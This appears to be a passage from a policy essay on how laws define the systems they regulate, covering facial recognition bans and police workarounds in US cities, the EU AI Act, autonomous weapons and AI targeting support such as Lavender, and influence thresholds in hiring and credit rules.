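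The wider wording also covers things few people would want to ban. Without an exception, a city department could not use a rescue drone whose software finds lost walkers by body heat, because the software detects a physiological characteristic from a distance and infers a location. The council did exempt fingerprints that officers take by hand and allowed phones that recognise their users, but it would probably need to add more exceptions as new products appear. The City of Sebastopol, also in California, has since adopted nearly the same definitions.

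### Purpose and timing: the EU ban

The EU's 2024 AI Act combines several of these approaches in one ban. Since February 2025 it has prohibited the use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. The ban applies only if all of these conditions hold.

| Condition | A case outside the ban because this condition fails |
|---|---|
| Somebody uses the system | A company builds it and offers it for sale |
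| It identifies people by comparing biometric data with a database | Software searches for a grey shirt and a backpack |
| People take no active part | Staff look into a camera to open an office door |
| Identification is live or nearly live | Police search last month's recordings |
| The place is open to the public | Cameras scan a prison yard |
| The purpose is law enforcement | A supermarket looks for known shoplifters on its own account |
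| No exception applies | Police look for a kidnapped child with a judge's permission |

Other rules still apply to some of these cases. The supermarket, for instance, has to comply with EU data protection law, which is strict about biometric data.

The exceptions let police use facial recognition to search for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. Police may also use it to act against a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism, and to locate or identify suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must permit this, and a court or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance.

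Whether a use counts as "law enforcement" depends on who is acting and why, which cannot be determined by inspecting the software. The Act partly deals with this by including activities that others carry out on the authorities' behalf. This covers a security firm that scans a square under a police contract, but a firm that scans it for its own clients and sometimes phones the police is a much harder case.

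The word "real-time" could have created an easy loophole. A police force could have held the video for two minutes, run the comparison, and told a court that it was searching a recording. The Act's definition prevents this by including "limited short delays in order to avoid circumvention". This is an anti-circumvention clause, a provision that extends a rule to other ways of reaching the restricted result. It sets no number of minutes. A sensible test would be whether officers could still find the person at or near the camera, since the ability to step in at once distinguishes live identification from a later search.

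Separate rules cover facial recognition on stored footage. The Act classes systems used for this as high-risk, and police who use one to look for a particular suspect or convict must get authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, either in advance or within 48 hours. They do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. The Act also forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person, and police may not base a decision that harms someone legally solely on the software's output. A force that filmed a peaceful march and ran every face through a database the following week would not breach the ban on live identification, but it would break the rule against untargeted searches.

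The high-risk duties do not yet apply, however. For now, national law and the EU's 2016 directive on police data govern such searches. The directive allows police to process biometric data for identification only where strictly necessary.

Treating live and stored footage separately makes sense if the main danger is that officers can intercept someone on the spot. It makes less sense if the danger is a record of people's movements, because a month of stored video can reveal far more about a person than a single live alert.

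### The result: "capable of tracking people"

In late 2020, New Orleans passed a rule that came close to naming a result. Alongside facial recognition, it banned "characteristic tracking", defined as software "capable of tracking people and/or objects" by traits such as size, age, speed, clothing, accessories and vehicle make, or by any other trait that could be used for tracking. According to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, the ordinance also named BriefCam, a program the city had used for years to search thousands of hours of footage for people and vehicles matching a description.

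This wording would have covered Track, including a version limited to shirts and bags, more than four years before MIT Technology Review reported on it. The council did not have to predict a new invention because the city had already used a similar tool.

The definition is too broad because it covers objects as well as people, and anything "capable of" tracking them. Read literally, it bans a traffic program that follows lorries through a junction to time the lights. It may also ban general video software that could track people but is not used to do so. A drafter could limit the clause to following a particular person across places or times. That would allow the traffic program, but it would also allow a search for a particular car, which usually leads to its owner. It would still ban a search for a missing child, so the rule would need an exception for that.

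A rule that bans a result also has to name the right one. A rule against "identifying" people would allow software to follow a woman from her home to a clinic and back without knowing her name, even though her address could then reveal who she is.

The New Orleans ban did not last in this form. In July 2022 the council voted 4–2 to let police request facial recognition in investigations of violent crime (Police Magazine, 2022). A later draft of the police manual, the New Orleans Police Department's *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, keeps separate definitions for face searches and characteristic tracking, which allows different conditions for each. To identify an unknown face, an officer would have to swear that other reasonable means had failed. A search by clothing would need reasonable suspicion and a lieutenant's written approval, but no such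 sworn statement. Under the draft, characteristic tracking should also not "rely on or capture personally identifiable features", which is hard to reconcile with searching for one man by his build, jacket and bag.

### When somebody else runs the search

Careful wording in a ban does not help much if the police can ask another organisation to do the search. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) reported that officers saw loopholes in the city bans. In 2024 The Washington Post used police documents to show that forces in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, had repeatedly asked officers elsewhere to run facial recognition on suspects' photos, according to PetaPixel's *Police Are Getting Around Legally Banned Facial Recognition* (2024).

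FindBiometrics' *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help* reports small numbers of requests. San Francisco police made five after the 2019 ban and got no matches, while Austin police made at least 13 after 2020. The true totals may be higher, because a phone call or a favour between colleagues leaves no document. San Francisco's former district attorney Chesa Boudin said, "Police are using it but not saying they are using it," according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. Even so, five known requests in about five years suggest that the ban made face searches rare in San Francisco, and SFist's *SFPD Skirting SF's Facial Recognition Ban* (2024) probably goes too far in suggesting that the ban may have been a sham.

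San Francisco's wording leaves unclear whether a city department may ask a neighbouring force to run a search. The ban covers face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device", and a neighbouring force's computer is neither. But the code also excuses a department that receives results by accident if it did not "request or solicit" them, which suggests the drafters meant requests to count as violations. Oakland's 2019 ordinance avoided the problem by expressly covering systems that other law enforcement agencies own and operate, according to Biometric Update's *Oakland moves closer to banning local agency use of facial recognition*.

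New Orleans has the longest record of searches run by outside agencies. In November 2020 the city told the ACLU of Louisiana that its police department "does not employ facial recognition software". Emails showed that detectives had a formal procedure for sending requests to the state police, and the department also had access through the FBI. Superintendent Shaun Ferguson said he had not known about this. He compared face searches to asking the public to name someone in a published photo, since witnesses also make mistakes. The council then banned any information derived from the technology, with an exception for evidence not generated "by, with the knowledge of, or at the request of the City".

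After the 2022 vote, police could again send requests to trained examiners at a state facility. The council had planned to require a judge's approval for each request but dropped the idea when the judges objected, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). Police seldom used this official route. A 2023 federal audit found 19 requests and one confirmed match, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation*, and slow processing had discouraged officers from using it.

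Project NOLA, a private network, was faster. The non-profit, which former police officer Bryan Lagarde founded in 2009, collects video from more than 5,000 cameras, most of them on the property of residents and businesses. About 200 can recognise faces live, and they look for some 250 people on its "hot lists". Officers with its app received an alert and a location when a camera spotted someone on a list. The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* points out that the 2022 rules were written on the assumption that the police would do the searching. It also reports that police used the alerts in dozens of arrests from 2023 on.

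Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) reports both sides' responses. Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick said she paused the alerts in April 2025, shortly before The Washington Post described the system, because they might violate the city's rules. She supports live facial recognition but would like the city to run its own system, arguing that "you cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise". Lagarde replied that a private network is more accountable because camera owners can unplug their cameras. But the people being scanned don't have that choice. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, worries about a "shell game" in which surveillance by private citizens lets the police avoid the legal limits on police surveillance.

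Lagarde also said that Project NOLA knew whom the police were looking for and still sent them "unsolicited" tips. A rule that bars only requests would allow these tips. The 2020 wording was stronger because it also excluded evidence generated with the city's knowledge, and a department that expects the tips can hardly say it doesn't know how Project NOLA produces them. A council member proposed an ordinance to authorise and regulate the arrangement, but Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reported a delay in September, and by December the proposal had stalled.

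The pause may have had little effect. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, describes emails, obtained by the privacy researcher Matthew Wollenweber through records requests, that show officers still sending photos to Lagarde in November 2025 so that he could locate suspects. One officer wanted video of a suspect wearing a particular bag before a robbery. The records end that month, so Stanley's view that the practice continued into 2026 is an inference, though a reasonable one.

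Wollenweber filed a complaint against the officers. The department dismissed it, reasoning that sending a photo to Project NOLA was not a "use" of facial recognition. Adding "request" to the rule would remove that argument, but the police would still judge complaints about their own officers.

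## Deciding what human approval exempts: autonomous weapons and targeting support

San Francisco's ban covers "semi-automated" face recognition, so an officer who reviews the software's matches is still using a banned technology. Rules on autonomous weapons, by contrast, apply to weapons that attack without human intervention, so one human approval between the machine's choice and the attack can exempt the whole system. Drafters have to decide whether approval should exempt a system and, if so, what the person approving must do.

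### The American definitions

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) points out that the directive defines an operator as a person. A second program that checks the first therefore does not count as an operator.

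A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It differs from an autonomous weapon only in who selects the targets, so it may still find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank them, time the shot and steer the munition. Examples include an air-to-air missile that homes in on the aircraft the pilot chose, and a drone that finds ten vehicles, ranks them and waits for an operator to tap one on a screen.

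Under the directive, both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode do not need this senior review. The operator's approval therefore exempts a weapon from the review but not from the rest of the directive. A program that compiles a target list and has no link to a weapon falls outside the directive.

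### The United Nations wording

The main international talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts (GGE) has discussed "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS) there since 2017 and can adopt a text only by consensus. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes such a system as an integrated combination of one or more weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. The June 2026 version kept those three verbs, according to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026).

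States argued over single words because each one changes which weapons the definition covers. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on "lethal", while most states wanted to delete it in case it created a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy objects. The draft kept the word but added that a system can still meet the definition even if it can be used without killing.

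India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to include "identify", since without it the talks might extend to ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding the word could make the definition too narrow. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* notes that the chair put the word back. Because a weapon must identify, select and engage a target to meet the definition, a government could now argue that a weapon falls outside it if a human performs any one of these functions. For example, it might have a soldier confirm that the shapes on a screen are tanks, then let the weapon choose which tank to hit and when.

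The text is firmer about approval given in advance, since a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human set its target parameters beforehand. On 4 September 2026, the last day of the group's work, In den Bosch also said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the group understood the words "is capable of" in the final version to govern the whole definition, and that neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function matters. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them.

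He then explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they name only a category and the weapon picks targets within it, the weapon is still autonomous. For example, an officer who sends a drone against any tank in a valley, rather than against a particular column, has not selected the target.

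A definition based on capability, unlike one based on intention, prevents a government from exempting a weapon by fitting an approval button that the software can bypass. On a plain reading, the American and UN definitions apply to some typical systems as follows.

| System | What the human does | US directive | UN definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile | Picks the aircraft and launches | Semi-autonomous | Outside |
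| Drone that cannot fire until someone taps a target | Taps a target | Semi-autonomous | Outside |
| The same drone with a setting that removes the tap | Taps a target, or doesn't | Autonomous in that setting | Inside, probably in both settings |
| Drone sent against any tank in a valley | Sets the category and the area | Autonomous | Inside |
| Software that ranks suspected fighters for air strikes | Approves each name | Not a weapon | Outside |

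In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states not to narrow the definition, which the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls "workable and principled". It objected to the draft rules that followed, which did not ban autonomous weapons that target people and no longer limited autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a time but is carrying only civilians again when the weapon strikes.

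The ICRC's proposed ban would cover any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence or has a target profile representing a person. It would not affect the software in the last row of the table, which also selects people but passes their names to an officer.

### Where the definitions stop in the targeting cycle

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several published doctrines into four phases of targeting. Commanders first set the overall goals. Staff identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack. Forces then carry out the mission by finding and attacking the person or object. Finally, analysts assess the result. The phases often overlap, and later ones feed back into earlier ones.

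Autonomous weapons belong to mission execution, so the definitions cover only that phase. Decision-support systems can work in all four phases, although Blanchard and Bruun think their use in setting goals is still more an aspiration than a reality. When staff are identifying targets, software can compare a person's movements with those of suspected fighters and nominate that person as a target, and a language model can suggest a munition. During execution, software can track a target's location. Israel reportedly has a system, "Where's Daddy?", that uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person arrives at a given place. After an attack, software can help estimate the damage.

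A single strike might use several of these tools. One program suggests a man as a target, and an analyst approves the choice. Another program reports that he is at home. An officer picks the bomb that a third program recommends, and a pilot drops it. Three people have each approved a step, and no autonomous weapon was involved. But the officer and the pilot had no reason to ask whether the man was a fighter, so if the first program was wrong, only the analyst could have caught the error. Adding more approvals later in the chain would not help unless someone checked again whether he was a fighter.

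The December draft's safeguards also apply only to systems inside its definition. They ask states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, to test weapons in realistic simulations, and to reduce automation bias. The draft therefore leaves out analysts who read ranked lists, although automation bias is a more immediate danger for them than for the crew of a weapon that does not need their approval.

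### Direct and indirect risk

Autonomous weapons and AI decision-support systems share many technical weaknesses. Their outputs can be hard to explain, poor data makes them perform worse, and they may fail in environments their developers did not plan for. For Blanchard and Bruun, the main difference is how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a farmer for a fighter will attack him unless something intervenes, so the risk is direct. The same mistake by a decision-support system harms him only if a person believes the output and acts on it, so the risk is indirect.

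Precautions for weapons therefore mostly set limits before launch on what the weapon can do, or let someone switch it off. Precautions for decision support have to ensure that users can challenge, correct or ignore the software's output.

A little arithmetic shows how indirect risk can become direct. Suppose that a program lists *N* people, that a share *e* of the names are wrong, and that reviewers catch a share *c* of the wrong ones. The number of people wrongly approved is

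*N × e × (1 − c)*

If a list of 1,000 names has an error rate of 10 per cent, 100 names are wrong. Reviewers who catch nine in ten of these errors leave 10 people wrongly approved, and those who catch one in twenty leave 95. If they catch none, the result is the same as if a weapon attacked everyone on the list by itself, but the system still falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because a human approved each name. Blanchard and Bruun call this use of decision support a "de facto" autonomous weapon. Estimating *c*, the share of errors that reviewers catch, takes experiments on how far people rely on software, because a signature on an approval form doesn't show it.

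The formula also shows why accuracy alone is a poor defence. If analysts working by hand produced 50 names with a 10 per cent error rate, 5 would be wrong. If a program produced 1,000 names with a 2 per cent error rate, 20 would be wrong, and reviewers would have less time to check each name.

Whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon or as decision support can depend on how forces set it up. The American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Some experimental programmes link decision support to fire control so that the software can cue a weapon automatically. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the line between the two kinds of system is partly a policy choice, and that regulators might do better to ask how tasks shift between human and machine during an operation.

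### Lavender

The best-known case comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war. They said the army approved wide use of the lists after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 per cent of them correct. They also said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure that the target was a man.

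The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of people approved for attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

The two accounts agree that the military has a database of suspected fighters and that analysts use such tools when they identify targets. The military had also publicly described another system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), as a way to produce targets quickly. All three numbers are allegations from unnamed officers, and the military has released no records that would confirm or refute them. Still, the officers' account is more than rumour, because they described work they said they had done themselves.

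If the figures are right, one person could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. About 3,700 of the names would have been wrong, and a check of the target's sex would have caught very few of them. The officers did not say that the army had attacked everyone on the list, so 3,700 is not an estimate of wrongful deaths.

Even on the officers' account, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon under either definition, because a human authorised each strike. The dispute is over whether the authorisation involved any judgment, and neither definition sets a minimum amount. A drafter could set one with a clause such as: "Human approval takes a system out of this rule only if the person approving can see the evidence for each recommendation, has the authority to reject it and has time to examine it." The approvals the officers described would fail the time requirement,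 while those the military described might meet all three requirements. An auditor could check both accounts against logs of how long each approval took and how many names the reviewers rejected.

### Language models in the 2026 strikes on Iran

Similar questions arose when the United States attacked Iran in 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that US Central Command had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, for intelligence assessment, target identification and simulated battles. The Washington Post reported that Palantir's Maven Smart System, a military platform that included Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and an order of priority.

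In March the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed that his forces were using advanced AI tools to sift through data in the campaign. He said the tools could do in seconds work that once took hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. He did not name the tools, so the account of a particular language model proposing targets rests on press reports. Neither his statement nor those reports show how long reviewers spent on each suggestion or how many they turned down.

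Cooper's assurance would satisfy both definitions, since a human who decides what to shoot has selected the target. A supplier whose contract barred only fully autonomous weapons would also have had no grounds to object. But it is unclear from the assurance how much of the selection was already complete when the human saw it.

### Whether to widen the weapons talks

Blanchard and Bruun set out three options. Governments could bring decision support into the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process for it, or take no specific approach and rely on general principles for military AI.

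The first option, covering targeting support in the Geneva talks, would use a decade of expertise on how people and machines share targeting decisions. But negotiators there deliberately avoid singling out AI, so they could neglect problems specific to it, such as the data it needs. They would also have to choose between covering only the few systems that most resemble weapons and covering so many that the discussion became superficial. A separate process could draw on human rights law and on AI rules from health care and policing. It would need new experts and several years, and its rules might contradict the weapons rules on systems that fall under both. The third option, a set of principles, is flexible but would probably be too general to prevent a particular misuse.

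Blanchard and Bruun think any of the three options is defensible, and they advise states to consider whether a dedicated process is needed. They don't say which governments favour which option, but public statements give a rough idea of where some of the main participants stand.

- Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, comes closest to the first option. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, speaks of autonomous weapons technology as including "AI in the targeting cycle".
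- The ICRC wants the Geneva definition kept, and has raised decision support in a separate UN discussion of military AI.
- Russia is closest to doing nothing specific. It sees no convincing case for new restrictions even on autonomous weapons, and wants each state to choose its own forms of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.
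- The United States prefers voluntary norms to new treaty rules for autonomous weapons, Jurist reports, which makes binding rules on decision support unlikely to appeal to it.

The UN General Assembly agreed in 2025 to hold informal exchanges on military AI in 2026. These could grow into a separate process, but according to Bruun and colleagues, most such discussions are still at the stage of exploring terms and concerns.

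One argument against restricting decision support is that the software can help armies obey the laws of war. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and take precautions. Software that maps hospitals and water mains or improves estimates of civilian harm could help with all of these. It might also flag a sentence about a school that a tired analyst reading two hundred pages may miss.

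Some software recommendations deserve more suspicion than others. A false warning that civilians are near a target usually causes a delay, while a false target nomination can lead an officer to kill someone. An estimate of civilian harm can discourage an attack or encourage one, because an officer may take a low number as permission. A rule could let software add warnings freely while requiring a person to verify any output that clears an attack.

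The other argument is that widening the talks could make them fail. Each of the 128 parties can block consensus, and armies already rely on decision support in current wars. The talks nearly failed even on the narrower subject. On 3 September 2026 In den Bosch deleted a paragraph on the manufacture and transfer of weapons that cannot be used lawfully, because some delegations rejected "shall" and he thought "should" might weaken existing duties, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria later complained that a few delegations had forced partly fundamental changes at the last minute. Delegations that objected to a definition broad enough to cover guided missiles would be unlikely to accept one that covered intelligence software.

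That is a strong reason to leave the definition alone, but it does little to justify leaving decision support without any rules. Existing law could partly fill this gap. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Blanchard and Bruun explain that the ICRC argues decision support built into a weapon platform is a "means", and software influencing how forces use weapons is a "method". A government could adopt this reading for its own purchases without anyone else's consent. But each state reviews its own systems, and not every state is a party to the protocol. Türkiye, for example, stated for the record in September that it is not.

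### The mandate adopted in November 2026

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, leaving the CCW's review conference to decide in November what to do with it. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

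The conference was due to end on 20 November but ran into the early hours of the next day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article that favours a treaty, describes how the mandate was weakened. On Friday afternoon the text proposed negotiating a "framework protocol". This became a "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then simply an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions.

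The expert group has until the end of 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. States will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after it is drafted. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to Jurist. The mandate does not cover decision support, so a system like Lavender will stay outside the talks as long as a human approves each name.

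## Setting the degree of influence that brings a system under the rule

Under the weapons definitions, a single approval exempts a targeting system, however little thought went into the approval. Lawmakers dealing with loans and jobs have instead tried setting an influence threshold, the degree of influence on a decision at which a rule begins to apply. Their wording ranges from "solely", which excludes most systems, to "materially influencing", which covers most systems that assess people.

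Suppose a company uses software to score 400 applicants for one job out of 100 and rank them, then invites ten to an interview. The software could influence that choice to different degrees. The company might let it reject everyone below 60 without anyone reading their CVs. A recruiter might glance at the list and invite the top ten, or read every CV and count the score as one criterion among three. The company might also switch off the scoring and use the software only to file CVs in a searchable database.

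### "Solely automated"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand that a human step in and contest the result.

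Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, such as when software rejects job applicants whom no person has reviewed. Read literally, "solely" would exclude any decision in which a human takes part, even if a recruiter only glances at the result. European data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines finalised in February 2018. Under the guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Article 22 therefore still applies when a recruiter forwards the software's list unopened, but the case of a recruiter who could strike names off the list and almost never does is much harder to classify.

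### Scores that others "draw strongly" on

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and supplies the score to banks. After a bank refused one applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for details of the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, and argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. If that was right, Article 22 protected almost nobody, because SCHUFA did not decide, and the bank, which did, generally could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

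In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected SCHUFA's argument and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to set up, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The Court of Justice added that a narrower reading would create a risk of companies circumventing Article 22 by separating the scoring from the decision.

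The ruling extends the word "decision" to an adjacent system earlier in the decision chain. If a vendor scores the 400 applicants and the employer invites the top ten after a glance, the vendor is probably making automated decisions, even though the employer does the hiring. The SCHUFA case was easy because lenders followed the score in "almost all cases", but the court gave no percentage. An employer that follows the ranking seven times in ten might or might not draw strongly on it. The vendor's legal position also depends on how its customers behave, which the vendor may not know.

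Some companies have proposed a higher threshold. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) reports that Workday, which sells recruiting software, has proposed policies that would apply only when AI is a "controlling" factor in a consequential decision. The paper points out that Workday could then argue that a product that merely collates several AI signals falls outside those rules.

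### New York City's weighting test

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It applies when an employer uses software that produces a "simplified output", such as a score or ranking, to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. The employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the year before its use. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

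The city's rules define "substantially assist or replace" with a three-part test. An employer meets it by doing any of the following.

- It relies only on the output and considers no other factor.
- It uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other.
- It uses the output to overrule conclusions reached from other factors, including human judgment.

The test looks more precise than "draws strongly", and it gives clear answers for several uses of the CV ranker. It covers an employer who rejects applicants without looking at their applications, or who invites the top ten after a glance. If the score counts for 30 per cent and two other criteria count for 35 per cent each, the law does not cover the ranker unless the employer also lets the score overrule the other criteria.

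On a literal reading, an employer can therefore escape the rule by splitting the software's score. Suppose the software produces a skills score worth 30 per cent and a personality score worth another 30, and an interview counts for 40. Neither score outweighs the interview, although the software supplies 60 per cent of the total.

Weight is also a poor guide to influence, because a criterion matters only if candidates differ on it. Take a final mark of

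*M = 0.3 × S + 0.7 × I*

where *S* is the software's score and *I* is the interview mark. If the scores run from 20 to 90, the software can move the final mark by 21 points. If the interviewers give everyone between 70 and 75, the interview can move it by only 3.5. The software settles most of the order, but the interview has more than twice its weight and the ranker falls outside the law.

### What happened in New York

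Outsiders can't see the weights an employer uses, so it is hard for them to tell whether employers comply. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 with published audits and 13 with notices for candidates.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may use no such software, others may use it but have concluded that it does not outweigh their other criteria, and some may be in breach. An employer's careers website does not show which of these is true. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which employers have so much discretion over whether the law covers them that a missing audit is not evidence of a violation.

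The same discretion affects what readers can learn from the published audits. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The tools may be that even-handed, but an employer with a worse result could have changed its weights or decided that the law didn't apply.

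In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about hiring software in roughly two years. When the auditors made test calls about such software to the city's helpline, three-quarters did not reach the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. An employer can still answer that its software falls below the threshold, but the gap suggests that the city's review was not thorough.

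Relying on complaints is a poor way to enforce this law, because a rejected applicant who never received a notice has no reason to suspect that software ranked her, let alone that its score counted for 40 per cent rather than 30.

### Colorado's "substantial factor"

Colorado's 2024 AI act set a much lower threshold. It covered any system that made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or health care. To count as substantial, a factor only had to assist in the decision, be able to change the outcome and come from an AI system.

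If a rule covers systems whose output is "capable of altering" a decision, nobody has to argue about how much weight the output carries. A CV ranker whose score counts for 30 per cent can change who gets an interview, so it is covered even when the recruiter reads every file. The employer can't avoid the rule by saying that the score made no difference in a particular case. The wording excludes little beyond outputs that nobody uses in the decision or that could not change it.

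The act never took effect in this form. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May with a narrower law on automated tools that "materially influence" a decision, a phrase close to the EU's. The new law is due to take effect in January 2027.

### "Materially influencing" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, among them education, policing and employment. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 6*).

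1. It checks that its product is an AI system at all, since the Act does not cover all software.
2. It checks whether the intended purpose is on the list. For hiring, the list includes targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates.
3. It checks whether the system profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate things like their work performance, health or reliability. If so, the system is always high-risk.
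4. It checks whether the system fits at least one of the four exemptions below.
5. It writes down its reasoning before putting the system on the market and registers the system in an EU database.

Most CV rankers fail at the third step because ranking applicants involves evaluating personal aspects, so their makers never reach the question of how much the ranking influences the recruiter.

The examples in the table come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

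| Exemption | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling evidence "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Replacing a decision with a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Checking anonymised past hires for bias | Deriving criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
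| Preparing for an assessment | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in the case |

### How the Commission reads the exemptions

The Commission's draft ties "materially influencing" closely to these four exemptions. A system does not materially influence a decision if it has no impact on the decision's substance, and thereby its outcome. This test does not add a fifth exemption, because the four are exhaustive. The Commission also wants authorities to read them narrowly, since they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A vendor therefore can't claim an exemption for its ranker just because the score counts for only 10 per cent.

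Requiring a person to approve a system's output doesn't by itself exempt the system either, which is nearly the opposite of how the weapons definitions treat human approval. The European Commission reasons that a human reviewer cannot change the purpose for which a company sells a system, so adding one has no effect on whether the system's use is on the high-risk list. The type of human involvement can still be evidence that a task is procedural, preparatory or a refinement of finished work.

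The draft also covers systems that a company has divided into parts. For example, a hiring product might have one module that extracts qualifications from CVs, another that compares them with the job description, and a third that books interviews, starting with the closest match. The extraction module might be exempt on its own. But if the combined output materially influences individual decisions, the Commission would assess all three modules as one system, and the extraction module would lose its exemption. The same applies to AI agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Procedural functions keep their exemption only if they are genuinely separable and do not feed outputs that materially influence an individual case.

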